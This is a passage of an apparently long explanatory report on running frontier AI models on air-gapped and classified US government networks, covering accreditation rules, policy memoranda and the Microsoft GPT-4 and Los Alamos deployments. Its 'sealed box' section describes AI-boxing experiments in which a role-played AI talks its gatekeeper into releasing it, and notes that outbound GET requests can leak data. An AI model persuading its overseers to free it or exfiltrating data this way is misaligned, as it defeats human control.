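# Frontier AI models on air-gapped and classified government networks

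## What an isolated government network is, and why AI models on one are an exception

The US government began running leading commercial AI models on networks with no connection to the public internet in 2024, and other governments followed later. These frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their time, belong to the same families that the public uses through phone apps and browsers. Analysts and military staff use them for familiar tasks such as working through documents, answering questions and writing code. Running them on an isolated network is unusual because a leading model normally runs on its developer's servers or a cloud partner's, constantly connected to the company that built it and, increasingly, to the rest of the web.

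### Where the model runs

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets their values, and anyone who has them can run the model on suitable hardware. To answer a question, a computer feeds the text through the weights and calculates, piece by piece, what text should follow. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not give ordinary customers the weights of their best models. Instead, a customer's prompt travels over the internet to a data centre, which runs the model and sends back the answer.

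That route lets the developer log the exchange, filter the prompt and the answer, suspend an account, or replace the model for every user at once. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), listed three layers of protection around the commercial version of Claude, Anthropic's model. Anthropic trains Claude to follow human values and intentions more reliably, and runs safeguards that detect harmful activity in real time and can sometimes intervene. It also holds users to a usage policy, which is a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses of the model.

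On an isolated network, the customer runs a copy of the model inside the network instead of sending data to the developer. The developer supplies the weights, either directly or through a contractor. Staff on the customer's side load them onto servers inside the network, test the model and open it to users, whose prompts never reach the developer. In Anthropic's case, the court found that the company's role ends once it has provided the model. Anthropic cannot see the Defense Department's prompts, and it cannot alter the model or shut it down once it is in place. The model keeps whatever it learned in training, but the developer loses live monitoring. The usage policy remains a contractual promise that the developer has no technical means of enforcing.

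These findings come from a lawsuit in which the government had accused Anthropic of being able to sabotage its own product, so the company had a strong reason to stress how little it controls. However, the government offered no evidence to the contrary and backed away from the accusation. The findings cover only Anthropic's arrangement, and other developers have negotiated different ones. Developers also cannot see how people use a model when they publish its weights for anyone to download, so this limitation is not unique to government networks.

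A model on an isolated network does not change with use. Manson (2024), in *Microsoft reveals AI that lives away from the internet for spies*, reported that the version of GPT-4 Microsoft had installed for US intelligence agencies could read files but not learn from them. Conversations do not change a commercial chatbot's weights either, but a company may collect those conversations and train the next version on them. An isolated network prevents that collection, and somebody has to carry in any improved model as a new set of weights.

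### Air gaps and classified networks

This kind of separation is usually called an air gap, but the term has several meanings. In the strict sense, two systems have no physical connection, and data moves between them only by hand. A colleague of Josefowitz quoted this standard glossary definition in a discussion among people who write security rules for the companies that issue website certificates, and wanted to add "or wirelessly", which the older wording omits (Josefowitz, 2022, *Definition of "Air Gapped"*). In its glossary entry for *logical perimeter*, NIST, the US standards agency, instead places the air gap at the point where a qualified person reviews a system's output before it goes any further. TechTarget also counts logical separation, in which encryption and access rules divide systems that may share equipment.

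Government customers and their suppliers tend to use "air-gapped" more loosely than the strict definition allows. Microsoft's executives described their 2024 installation as air-gapped, yet it was a cloud service on a special government network, and about 10,000 people could in theory have reached it. According to Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)*, the company's cloud for secret data runs from three regions more than 500 miles apart and connects directly to the military's secret network. In this report, an air gap means the absence of any connection between a network and the public internet, so that data crosses only by controlled transfer. An air-gapped network can still join many bases, agencies and contractors, with guarded points where approved material passes in or out. A model on it can be in contact with thousands of people and with whatever databases its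 operators attach.

Whether a system needs such a gap depends first on the information it holds. The United States grades information by the harm that disclosure would do. Unclassified information is the lowest level, although some of it, known as controlled unclassified information, still needs protection under a law or government-wide policy. The higher levels are confidential, secret and top secret, with top secret reserved for material whose release could do exceptionally grave damage to national security. A classified network is one that the government has approved for secret or top secret information through accreditation, an official decision that a system may handle data of a given sensitivity.

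The Defense Department (the Department of War, in the current administration's usage) has a further scale for cloud services, called Impact Levels (IL). The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which runs the department's networks, sets out the rules in its *Cloud Service Provider Security Requirements Guide* (2025). The scale has no levels 1 or 3 because DISA merged them into the others years ago, as FedScoop reported at the time in *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

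| Level | What it may hold | How users reach it |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other low-sensitivity unclassified data | The internet |
| IL4 | Controlled unclassified information | Mainly NIPRNet, the department's unclassified network |
| IL5 | Controlled information needing more protection, and unclassified national security systems | Mainly NIPRNet |
| IL6 | Classified information up to secret | SIPRNet, the department's secret network, or other approved circuits |

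The official scale in DISA's guide stops at secret, and other policies cover anything higher. Pentagon announcements nonetheless use the label "IL7", which is not in the guide. DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, a May 2026 report, explains the label as covering top secret and other highly sensitive work.

Isolation begins at IL6. A model at IL5 has extra protections but is not cut off from the internet, because NIPRNet has gateways to it. At IL6, DISA requires the provider to dedicate an entire infrastructure to government use and keep it separate from everything else the provider runs. The agency expects that infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of the commercial one. A great deal of military AI use happens on connected networks. The department's own AI platform, GenAI.mil, works at IL5, and more than 1.3 million of the department's personnel had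 used it by May 2026.

An offline language model is unremarkable to the people who run classified networks, where every program is offline, including spreadsheets. It is an exception only by the standards of the AI industry, and in two ways. The industry has spent several years connecting its models to more and more things, while an older body of writing had assumed that the most powerful models would be the disconnected ones.

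### The sealed box

That older assumption is called boxing, which means keeping an AI system cut off from the world so that it cannot do harm. *AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a message to a mailing list, presents the idea as a dialogue. One speaker asks why the builders of an AI should not keep it in "sealed hardware", with a single channel to its programmers, until they are convinced that it is safe. The other replies that this might hold a machine less intelligent than a human, but that a more intelligent one would talk its keepers into releasing it, because "humans are not secure".

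Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, offered to demonstrate by playing the AI in a private text chat lasting at least two hours. The gatekeeper would be a volunteer who was sure of being able to refuse to let the AI out. The LessWrong Wiki's *AI Boxing* counts five such games by Yudkowsky and 26 by another player, Justin Corwin, and reports that the gatekeeper let the AI out on many occasions though not all. The games are weak evidence about machines, because the players were human and the rules kept the conversations secret. Yudkowsky himself called the results "strictly anecdotal". The games do show that the disagreement was about whether isolation would work, since both speakers in the dialogue assume that somebody would think of sealing the machine off.

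The best-known discussion of the idea is in the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Bostrom classed boxing as a form of capability control, which limits what a system can do, as opposed to methods that shape its goals. A box could restrict both the system's physical means of acting and the information that passes in and out. Because the danger comes from the system itself, the case for boxing it grows stronger as it becomes more capable.

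In his rules, Yudkowsky listed openings that a real AI "could obviously use to get loose", including an internet connection that was nominally for input only but could send arbitrary GET commands. A GET command is the request a browser makes when it asks a website for a page. It looks like it only reads, but the address in the request can carry data, so a program allowed to fetch any address can also send messages out.

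### Connecting the models, 2023 to 2026

On 23 March 2023 OpenAI gave ChatGPT more or less that connection. *ChatGPT plugins* (2023) introduced add-ons that could serve as "eyes and ears" for a language model. One was a text-based browser limited to GET requests, which kept the model from submitting forms. OpenAI wrote that this limit reduced certain risks without eliminating them. Another tool ran code written by the model in an environment with no internet access, which OpenAI described as the right tradeoff to begin with. Its testers had found that plugins without safeguards could send fraudulent emails and get around safety restrictions, so OpenAI added safeguards and released the tools gradually.

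Yudkowsky's old warning was about a mind far beyond the human level, which the ChatGPT of 2023 was not, so it would be unfair to read this as a developer ignoring it. The restrictions then loosened as the models improved, which is harder to reconcile with boxing.

In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a computer by looking at the screen, moving the cursor, clicking and typing. *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024) reported that the model scored only 14.9% on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, when working from screenshots alone, and 22% when allowed more steps. Anthropic released it with new classifiers, programs that flag when a model is using a computer and whether harm is occurring. In January 2025 OpenAI's *Introducing Operator* (2025) described an agent that typed and clicked in its own browser, so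 the ban on filling in forms no longer applied. By July, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT agent* (2025) described a model that had a whole computer to work on and could plan a meal and buy the ingredients.

The agents of late 2026 run in the background and act without waiting for each instruction. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) announced a personal agent that runs on a dedicated cloud computer, keeps working after its owner closes the app, and can send email, negotiate a bill or pay for things with a one-time card number. OpenAI followed on 29 September with Dots, which each have their own cloud computer, work across the user's connected apps and are powered by the frontier model GPT-6 Astra (Fried, 2026, *Meet OpenAI's "dots"*). Dots went first to the more expensive plans, then to a cheaper one on 2 December (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*).

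Developers still take precautions, but they now supervise models instead of disconnecting them. For example, a second agent, the Sentinel, has to approve anything Muse sends to the internet, and Muse asks its owner before it sends an email or buys anything. Much of this supervision depends on the developer being able to see the model at work or change the system around it. On a classified network, the model is disconnected again and the developer can no longer see it at work.

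A model can also be online but largely hidden from its developer. Meta has promised a version of its Muse agent for which only the user holds the encryption key. The agent would be fully online, but Meta could not read the user's data or conversations. Each case therefore requires checking separately whether the model can reach the internet and whether its developer can watch it.

### Three explanations for the isolation

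The simplest explanation for why some frontier models run in isolation, despite a strong trend the other way, is secrecy. William Chappell, the Microsoft executive in charge of the 2024 project, told Manson that the worry was a model that might learn from analysts' questions "and then somehow reveal that information". If secrecy is the whole explanation, the same model should be online for unclassified work and offline for secret work.

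Procurement and customer demand help explain why these particular models are on closed networks at all, and on whose terms. Lauren Kahn, an analyst at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and a former Pentagon adviser, told DefenseScoop that defence staff should have "the same capabilities civilians have in their everyday lives". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, said it was irresponsible to rely on any one supplier. Considerations like these would lead a department to buy whatever the public is using, from several companies at once, and to resist any supplier that wanted a say in how it used the product. Secrecy could still be the reason for the gap itself.

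The remaining possible reason for isolating a model, and the one the boxing literature would suggest, is fear of what it might do. In that case, the strongest models would be the most isolated, even when they handled nothing secret, and the demand would probably come from the developer or a safety regulator rather than the office that guards the data. Developers do act on such fears. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026), OpenAI launched Dots less than a day after it had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns. But its precaution was to postpone the release, and the model already on sale got its own cloud computer that same week.

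Telling these explanations apart means asking who required each installation to be isolated, what reason they gave, and who could still see what the model was doing or switch it off once the weights were inside.

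## The security rules that keep classified work off the internet

In the United States, security rules written for computers in general require commercial models that work on classified documents to be kept off the internet. An executive order restricts who may see classified information. A statute puts the computers that hold it in a special legal category, and the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies each have a procedure for approving those computers.

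### From the secret document to the closed network

The 2009 executive order on classified information allows people to see a classified document only if an agency has found them eligible, they have signed a nondisclosure agreement, and they need the information for their work. It also bars anyone from taking classified information off official premises without authorisation, and requires agency heads to keep unauthorised people out of any automated system that handles such information.

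These clauses rule out an ordinary chatbot, though they mention neither the internet nor AI. An analyst who pasted a secret cable into a public AI service would be sending it to a company's data centre, where the staff have no clearance and no need to know. That is an unauthorised disclosure regardless of how the model handles the text, just as forwarding the cable to a private email account would be.

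In 2014, Congress replaced similar earlier provisions with the current definition of a "national security system," found in Title 44 of the U.S. Code. A computer system meets the definition if it is used for intelligence, military codes, or command of forces or weapons, or is otherwise critical to a military or intelligence mission. A system also qualifies if it is protected at all times by the procedures for classified information, regardless of what software it runs.

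The U.S. Code's *National security systems* requires the head of an agency that runs such a system to protect it in proportion to the harm that unauthorised access, use, disclosure or disruption would cause. "Unauthorised use" might arguably cover an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, but the wording fits an intruder or a leak much better.

Under these rules, whether a system must be isolated from the internet depends on the secrecy of its data, not its military importance. DISA allows unclassified national security systems at Impact Level 5, which is not cut off from the internet. A model that helped direct troops using only unclassified data could stay at that level. If someone added a secret document, the model would have to move to Impact Level 6 and the closed network.

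### Approving a cloud for secret data

The government approves commercial clouds for unclassified work through FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program. An accredited outside assessor checks a cloud service against a standard list of security controls, and agencies can then rely on the result instead of each repeating the assessment. FedRAMP does not cover classified information, but DISA uses FedRAMP's strictest list, called High, as the base for Impact Levels 5 and 6 and adds more controls, including a set for classified systems.

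Isolation becomes a requirement at Impact Level 6. According to Microsoft's summary, the provider must house its dedicated infrastructure in a building approved for classified processing and connect it only to SIPRNet. The requirement covers processing, storage and the "management plane" (the tools the provider uses to run the service).

The rule about management tools removes the internet connections that AI developers normally use to monitor and update a model. DISA presumably wrote it to prevent leaks and intrusions, since it also applies to providers of email or databases. A developer could still monitor its model from inside the network, but only with cleared staff and the customer's permission.

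DISA's guide has chapters on topics such as data separation, staff vetting, buildings, penetration testing and incident reporting, but none on AI.

### How the intelligence agencies approve a system

The intelligence agencies have their own procedure for authorising systems, known as ICD 503. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current version, *Intelligence Community Information Environment Risk Management*, on 25 October 2024 to replace a directive from 2015. A security assessor first examines the system. A separate authorising official, who must be a government employee and is normally the agency's chief information officer, then authorises it, authorises it with conditions, or refuses.

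Officials must make this decision for each system on each level of network, so approval on a secret network does not carry over to a top secret one. To limit duplication, ODNI tells agencies to accept one another's security assessments wherever practical. Agencies must also accept certain approvals by the other members of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand.

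Authorising officials have a lot of discretion. They are supposed to weigh security against the mission, the budget, the schedule, counterintelligence and civil liberties, among other things. An official who distrusted a model's behaviour could presumably refuse it or attach conditions. But ODNI grades a system's potential impact by the consequences of a breach, meaning a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability. A confident wrong answer from a model is not a breach in that sense. The directive does not mention AI, although ODNI issued it one day after the White House released a major memorandum on AI in national security.

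### What the Pentagon means by "IL7"

In May 2026 the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy AI on its "IL6" and "IL7" networks, although DISA's guide for cloud providers has no level 7. DISA's *Cloud Computing Mission Owner Security Requirements Guide* (2025), the companion guide for the parts of the department that buy cloud services, also goes no higher than secret. An older edition of DISA's cloud rules had a section called "Beyond Level 6", but DISA removed it in 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to the *CC SRG v1r2 Revision History*. AWS, Amazon's cloud business and one of the eight companies, lists Defense Department approvals for its clouds at levels 2, 4, 5 and 6.

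DISA's guide for providers says the intelligence community offers approved cloud services above the secret level. "IL7" is therefore most likely shorthand for such top secret clouds, which officials approve outside DISA's scale. The label makes the announcement hard to check because IL7, unlike IL6, has no public rulebook. DefenseScoop could not establish whether all eight companies were already authorised for classified networks, and Pentagon spokespersons did not answer its questions.

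### Taking a commercial model to secret documents

If a military command wants a publicly sold model to summarise secret reports, the developer needs a facility clearance before it can do any of the classified work itself. This clearance is the government's finding that a company may handle classified information. The developer's employees also need personal clearances before they can see any of that information. Anthropic received a top secret facility clearance from the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency after 18 months of vetting, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Since the clearance belongs to the company, it should not have to repeat the vetting for each new model.

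A developer could build its own secret cloud to run the model, but it would need a federal contract, dedicated infrastructure and a government assessment of the building. It is much easier to use a cloud that already has approval, such as Microsoft's or the AWS Secret Region. The developer's service then inherits the approvals for the underlying machines and buildings. DISA still requires a separate assessment of the service, because the application has to meet many of the same security controls.

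The service needs two approvals, one from DISA and one from the command. The command, or another part of the department, has to sponsor it. An outside assessor tests the security controls, DISA's own assessors write up the overall risk, and DISA's authorising official grants a provisional authorisation, which means the service is secure enough to hold data at that level. The command's own authorising official then considers the risk of using it with these documents and for this purpose. If the risk is acceptable, the official signs an authority to operate, and staff can start using the model on the secret reports.

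None of these steps, as DISA describes them, tests how the model behaves, such as whether it invents facts or follows malicious instructions hidden in a document. The command could ask for such a test, and its official could make approval depend on the result. DISA can revoke the provisional authorisation later, but only if the provider loses its FedRAMP approval or stops meeting its security responsibilities.

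US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. The Defense Department began using Claude Gov, a version for national security customers, in March 2025, three months before Claude received its FedRAMP High and Impact Level 4 and 5 authorisation for sensitive unclassified data.

This is probably because Anthropic went in through other companies. The court found that the department used Claude Gov through partner platforms, and DefenseScoop reported that Claude reached classified work through Palantir, a defence software contractor. A partner with an approved system can add a model to it much faster than a newcomer can build one. The 18 months is therefore a poor guide to how long the whole process takes. It is the only duration the court gives in its account of Anthropic's approvals, and the other steps can happen at the same time.

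### What AI policy has added since 2024

The White House introduced AI-specific rules for this kind of work in *Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the memorandum of 24 October known as NSM-25. A companion framework restricted some uses of AI and set minimum practices for managing its risks. ODNI built both into *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive for the intelligence agencies signed three days before the change of administration in January 2025.

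The directive does cover how a model behaves. Agencies must keep testing their AI for unexpected shifts in performance, audit it, enter each model in a central registry, and have a process for approving each use. Their chief AI officers take part in accreditation "when necessary". But an agency can waive the minimum risk practices as long as it reports the waiver within three days.

ODNI also requires an AI system to run on equipment approved for the classification of the data it is working with, of any data it could reveal or recreate, and of "the capabilities that the AI itself reveals". The part about recreating data is specific to machine learning. A model trained on top secret reports might reproduce passages from them, so it has to stay on a top secret system even when the question is harmless. Its answers also take the highest classification of anything it has been exposed to, unless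 official guidance allows otherwise. This formalizes a worry that Microsoft's William Chappell described in 2024. The part about capabilities is less clear, but it presumably covers tools that would show an adversary what an agency can do.

In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced NSM-25 and its associated guidance with *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). This left the intelligence directive citing a framework that was no longer in force, and agencies have orders to update their policies. In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026), the administration complained that NSM-25 had "burdened American AI adoption with ideological mandates". The privacy group EPIC took the opposite view in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*, arguing that the new memorandum "pays lip service"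 to civil liberties and gives agencies little idea of how to protect them. The two sides disagreed about speed and rights but did not dispute the isolation of classified networks.

NSPM-11 requires national security AI to be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Controllable means that someone can monitor what the system does and correct it. The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure, "through contractual clauses or other means", that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify a system the military depends on without the government's knowledge and approval. An isolated network makes it easy to keep the vendor out, but it also makes the model harder to monitor because the people who know it best are outside the network. The agency therefore needs its own staff and tools to do that work.

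The White House memorandum gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to write a governance policy for AI in national security systems. It set a 120-day deadline, 3 October, for submitting standard test methods, which can stay classified, and for changing procurement to bring in the newest models quickly and close the gap with what the public can use. The memorandum calls for rigorous testing but does not expressly require models to pass a test before they enter a classified network. An agency under pressure to adopt new models quickly could easily end up testing them after they arrive.

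Other testing requirements do not settle this either. *Title 50, §3334m* of the U.S. Code requires the intelligence community's chief AI officer to set risk-based testing standards and provide secure places to run the tests. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported in August that the National Security Agency (NSA) has a key role in a new government programme for testing AI models. The programme is voluntary, and the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined.

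A week after NSPM-11, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026) rewrote the general cybersecurity policy for these systems, replacing a directive from 1990 and a memorandum from 2022. It keeps the separation between classification levels, and the NSA's director sets the requirements for the guarded links that pass approved material between them. The separation can be "between systems or on the same system", so the policy also allows arrangements without a physical gap.

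Under the same memorandum, when a national security system faces a serious information security threat, the NSA's director can order the agency responsible to take "any lawful action" with respect to the system's operation. That would presumably include switching off a model. This emergency power also covers systems that a contractor runs for the government. To use it against a misbehaving model, an official would have to show that the misbehaviour threatened information security, which would be easy if the model were leaking secrets and harder if it were giving bad advice.

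The rules that require isolation are older than frontier models. The access rules date from 2009, the current definition of a national security system dates from 2014, and DISA had a security level for secret clouds by 2016. AI policy since 2024 has added tests, registries and a rule for models that take in classified information, but it has not changed the basic requirement. A spreadsheet of secret troop movements and a frontier model that processes it must both stay on the same closed network. These rules would allow both online if the figures were public.

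## Microsoft's GPT-4 for US intelligence agencies, 2024

On 7 May 2024 Microsoft announced that it had put a version of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, on a cloud that serves US intelligence agencies and has no connection to the internet. Microsoft had opened this cloud, Azure Government Top Secret, to customers in August 2021, as Waters reported in *Microsoft Goes Live with 'Top Secret' Azure Cloud for Feds* (2021), about a year and a half before OpenAI released GPT-4. Agencies wanted to use GPT-4 on top secret documents that were already on closed networks, so Microsoft had to make the model work there, and nobody had to decide whether GPT-4 itself needed isolating.

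### Rebuilding an online service inside a closed network

The work took 18 months. Its leader, William Chappell, was an electrical engineer who had worked at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. He told Manson that his team had not been sure how to approach the work when they started in 2022.

Copying the weights onto the network was probably the simplest part. On a public cloud, a model depends on many other online services to identify users, store files, search documents and record activity. A closed network cannot reach these services, so it needs its own copies. It also needs enough AI chips of its own, because it cannot use spare capacity in other data centres when demand rises. Microsoft gave few engineering details in 2024, but said it had overhauled an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa and moved the "key elements that support" the model onto the isolated cloud as well.

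Later announcements show that a model on a classified network needs many other services around it. In January 2025, the intelligence community approved the OpenAI service for top secret work along with 25 other Microsoft products, including databases and identity systems. In spring 2026, the separate cloud for secret data still lacked some of the usual services. Microsoft's product roadmap listed its agent service there as forecast and its Content Safety product, which screens text and images for harmful material, as only planned. The OpenAI service normally has its own filters, so the model may still have been filtered. The roadmap also listed several services for transferring data into the secret cloud from less sensitive ones.

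### What the model could do, and who could watch it

The 2024 installation could read files, answer questions and write code, but it could not browse the web. Chappell said the government's model stayed "clean" because its weights were static.

The air gap protected secrets from outsiders, while the static weights helped keep the model from passing material between its own users. The model had about 10,000 potential users, who would not all have been entitled to see one another's material. Even on an air-gapped network, a model that learned from one analyst's prompts might have repeated them to another. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, described the wider problem in SecurityWeek's *Insider Q&A* as getting the benefits of AI while respecting the agency's rules on compartmentalising information. In many cases, he said, the data was separated for legal rather than security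 reasons.

A static model can still use new information if the software around it finds relevant documents and adds their text to the prompt. This is called grounding, and the model retains nothing from it. Microsoft offered agencies both grounding and fine-tuning, which is further training on a customer's data, in *Unlocking new possibilities* (2025). Fine-tuning changes the weights, but only in that customer's copy of the model, which then falls under the intelligence community's rule on data that a model could recreate.

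Microsoft also promised that prompts and answers would stay inside the top secret cloud, that OpenAI, which had trained the model, would not have access to them, and that nobody would use them to improve Microsoft's products. Microsoft did not say in that announcement whether its own cleared staff could read the prompts. Presumably both Microsoft, as the cloud's operator, and the agency using the service could suspend it.

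Gizmodo's *Pentagon Reportedly Used Microsoft Workaround to Test OpenAI Models, Despite Ban* relayed a Wired report, based on unnamed sources, that the Pentagon had experimented with OpenAI's models through Microsoft in 2023, when OpenAI's own policy still prohibited military use. If that is right, selling through a partner had already weakened OpenAI's control over its models before Microsoft put GPT-4 on an air-gapped network.

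### The reasons people gave at the time

Chappell worried that information could leak through analysts' questions, and Manson mentioned the risk that somebody would deliberately hack the data. Both are reasons to protect the information in any program that handles it.

Sheetal Patel, an assistant director of the CIA, told a conference in April 2024 that there was "a race to get generative AI onto intelligence data" and that the first country to do it would win. "And I want it to be us," she said. A race explains why the agencies wanted GPT-4 and were in a hurry to get it, but not the air gap, which must have slowed them down.

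The CIA already had a chatbot, Osiris, for unclassified material that was public or commercially available. The agency had built it on models from several commercial suppliers, and thousands of analysts across the 18 intelligence agencies were using it, according to Bajak (2024), in *U.S. intelligence agencies were using generative AI 3 years before ChatGPT*. The agencies were therefore willing to use commercial models without a top secret cloud when the material was unclassified, which is consistent with secrecy being the reason for GPT-4's isolation.

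Mulchandani compared generative AI to a "crazy, drunk friend" because it could be insightful but also made things up. Bajak reported that officials also worried that an adversary might steal a model or poison it (corrupt it so that it misleads users), and that a model might contain personal data that officers had no authority to see. An air gap makes theft harder, but it does little about a model poisoned before it arrived or personal data already in the weights.

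Neither Chappell nor any of the officials Manson and Bajak quoted said that GPT-4 had to be isolated because of what it might do. John Beieler, who led AI work at the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, came closest to citing a danger from the model itself. He did not want agencies to deploy something quickly and discover two or three years later that it had "some emergent behavior that we did not anticipate". Bajak gave the example of agencies using AI to explore biological and cyber weapons. But Beieler was explaining why the agencies were adopting AI cautiously, not why they kept it off the internet.

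### Doubts at GCHQ

Some of the strongest public doubts came from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and mainly concerned whether the models were good enough. In January 2024 its chief data scientist, whom the agency identifies only as Adam C, wrote *Large language models and intelligence analysis* with Richard Carter, a researcher at the Alan Turing Institute's security centre. They suggested that a model might help to draft reports as "an extremely junior analyst" would, with supervision and substantial revision. They wanted models to provide verifiable sources and explain their conclusions.

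They also said that being able to update models "live" with new information was a fundamental requirement. Microsoft's installation did not meet this requirement because the model's weights were static, although grounding could supply some of the missing information.

Adam C and Carter warned that systems such as AutoGPT could take actions in the real world and create unforeseen security risks. AutoGPT, an experimental program, linked a series of prompts to GPT-4 and gave the system internet access so that it could carry out complex tasks semi-autonomously. This warning could have supported keeping a model offline even when it handled nothing secret, but they did not propose isolation as the remedy.

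Adam C was blunter at the Turing Institute in April 2024, calling language models "a really sketchy technology" for analysts with an obligation to be right. He also said that whenever people got excited about models reasoning, it turned out to be memorisation. The Stack reported both remarks, relying on posts by Shashank Joshi of the *Economist*. The claim about memorisation no longer holds for later models, but analysts still need to know where a fact came from.

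In the same talk, he reportedly described AI as very valuable for analysis behind the scenes, so his remarks were not a rejection of AI by GCHQ. The UK government also published the findings of an independent report, jointly commissioned by GCHQ, that recommended treating AI as a valuable tool for national security decision makers.

### From switched on to approved

The service went live on Thursday, 2 May 2024, but the intelligence community had not yet tested or accredited it when Chappell said that month, "It is now deployed, it's live." DefenseScoop's *OpenAI's GPT-4o gets green light for top secret use* later described the 2024 installation as available to the Defense Department for testing. The figure of 10,000 people was therefore an estimate of potential access, not a count of analysts using GPT-4 in their daily work.

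Microsoft announced the approval on 16 January 2025, eight and a half months after the service went live. The approval was granted under ICD 503, the intelligence agencies' authorisation procedure, and covered the Azure OpenAI Service, through which Microsoft sells OpenAI's models. By then, the service offered GPT-4o, a newer model that could also handle images.

The service was approved for secret data slightly later than for top secret data because a different authority was responsible. DISA authorised it at Impact Level 6 in early February 2025. Phillips (2025), in *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels*, announced this in April and named Palantir as an early adopter on both the secret and top secret clouds. Microsoft described the approvals in its announcements in terms of security and compliance, and did not mention any test of how the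 models behaved.

### Newer models, and a growing gap

In December 2025 Microsoft announced more powerful Nvidia H200 chips for the two classified clouds, according to the list of posts on its *Azure Government* blog. A month later it added a much newer model, GPT-5.2 (Microsoft, *Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability*, 2026), which OpenAI had released to the public only in December. Microsoft said it had sped up its timetable partly because government customers had asked for faster access to advanced models.

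For a while, the classified clouds had a newer model than Microsoft's unclassified government cloud, where GPT-5.1 was the newest model listed in spring 2026. Hardware may be part of the reason, since the product roadmap showed H200 machines on the secret cloud but not on the unclassified one. GPT-5.2, the stronger model, was already available to the public, so Microsoft was not trying to confine it to the more isolated clouds.

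In September 2026, Microsoft added three GPT-5.6 models and a service for building agents to the unclassified cloud, but its announcement, *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026), did not include the secret and top secret clouds. A month earlier, Sanfilippo's *Azure Government* (2024, updated 2026), a roadmap from the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft, had still listed GPT-5.2 for those clouds. By 17 November, Microsoft (2026) was selling GPT-6.2 Astra to ordinary business customers.

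Microsoft may have installed newer models on the classified clouds without announcing them. If it has not, intelligence analysts who rely on those clouds are using a model that is almost a year old, despite the White House's June 2026 order to close the gap with publicly available models.

When Microsoft announced GPT-5.2, it said it was still improving "observability, safety guardrails, and security posture" for classified deployments, as well as support for agents. Observability is how well operators, who must monitor the system in OpenAI's place, can see what it is doing.

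### Who was first

Three companies have claimed to be first, but for different things. Scale AI, which supplies data and software for AI, made the earliest claim. In May 2023 it announced it was deploying the first large language model on a classified network, for the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, according to Intelligence Community News' *Scale AI deploying first LLM on a government classified network*. The model was part of Donovan, a platform for military planning and decisions.

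A year later, a senior Microsoft executive told Manson that GPT-4 was the first major large language model to operate fully separated from the internet. The word "major" matters because people could already run smaller models on a disconnected computer, and Scale AI had announced its classified deployment the year before.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, made a claim about Anthropic as a developer, calling it "the first frontier AI company to deploy our models" on the government's classified networks. Anthropic repeated the claim in *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* and said it had supported the military since June 2024, a month after Microsoft's installation went live.

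Microsoft therefore had a frontier model on a top secret network before Anthropic did. Anthropic can still claim to be the first frontier developer to deploy its own model, because Microsoft was hosting OpenAI's. OpenAI did not agree to deploy its models itself on the Defense Department's classified network until February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic's* (2026).

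The distinction is narrower than it sounds, because Anthropic also relied on other companies, with Palantir and Amazon Web Services operating the software platforms and cloud services that hosted Claude, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic might also have been the first to have a model approved for everyday work. Agencies began using Claude in 2024, while Microsoft's service did not receive its top secret approval until January 2025. But Anthropic's two statements do not give an accreditation date for Claude, so the order of approval is unclear from them.

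## OpenAI's model weights at Los Alamos National Laboratory

In May 2025 OpenAI delivered the weights of o3, then its leading reasoning model, to Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico, to run on a supercomputer called Venado. A reasoning model works through a problem at length before it answers. Los Alamos, which built the first atomic bombs, is one of the three main US nuclear weapons laboratories. The weights went onto the laboratory's own machine, whereas the Microsoft installation had kept an OpenAI model in the cloud of OpenAI's main computing partner.

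### The agreement

OpenAI and the laboratory announced their agreement on 30 January 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) said it would move Venado to a classified network and share it with researchers from the other two weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. All three laboratories belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons. In *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025), OpenAI promised "o1 or another o-series model" and said it would work with Microsoft, but did not explain what Microsoft would do.

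Two weeks earlier, the intelligence community had approved Microsoft's OpenAI service for top secret work, so parts of the government were gaining the option to rent a model on a closed cloud. Los Alamos probably had less need to rent one. Its Venado supercomputer, built in 2024, already had 2,560 Nvidia chips suited to running large models, and the laboratory held the weapons data its scientists wanted to work on.

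### When the customer holds the weights

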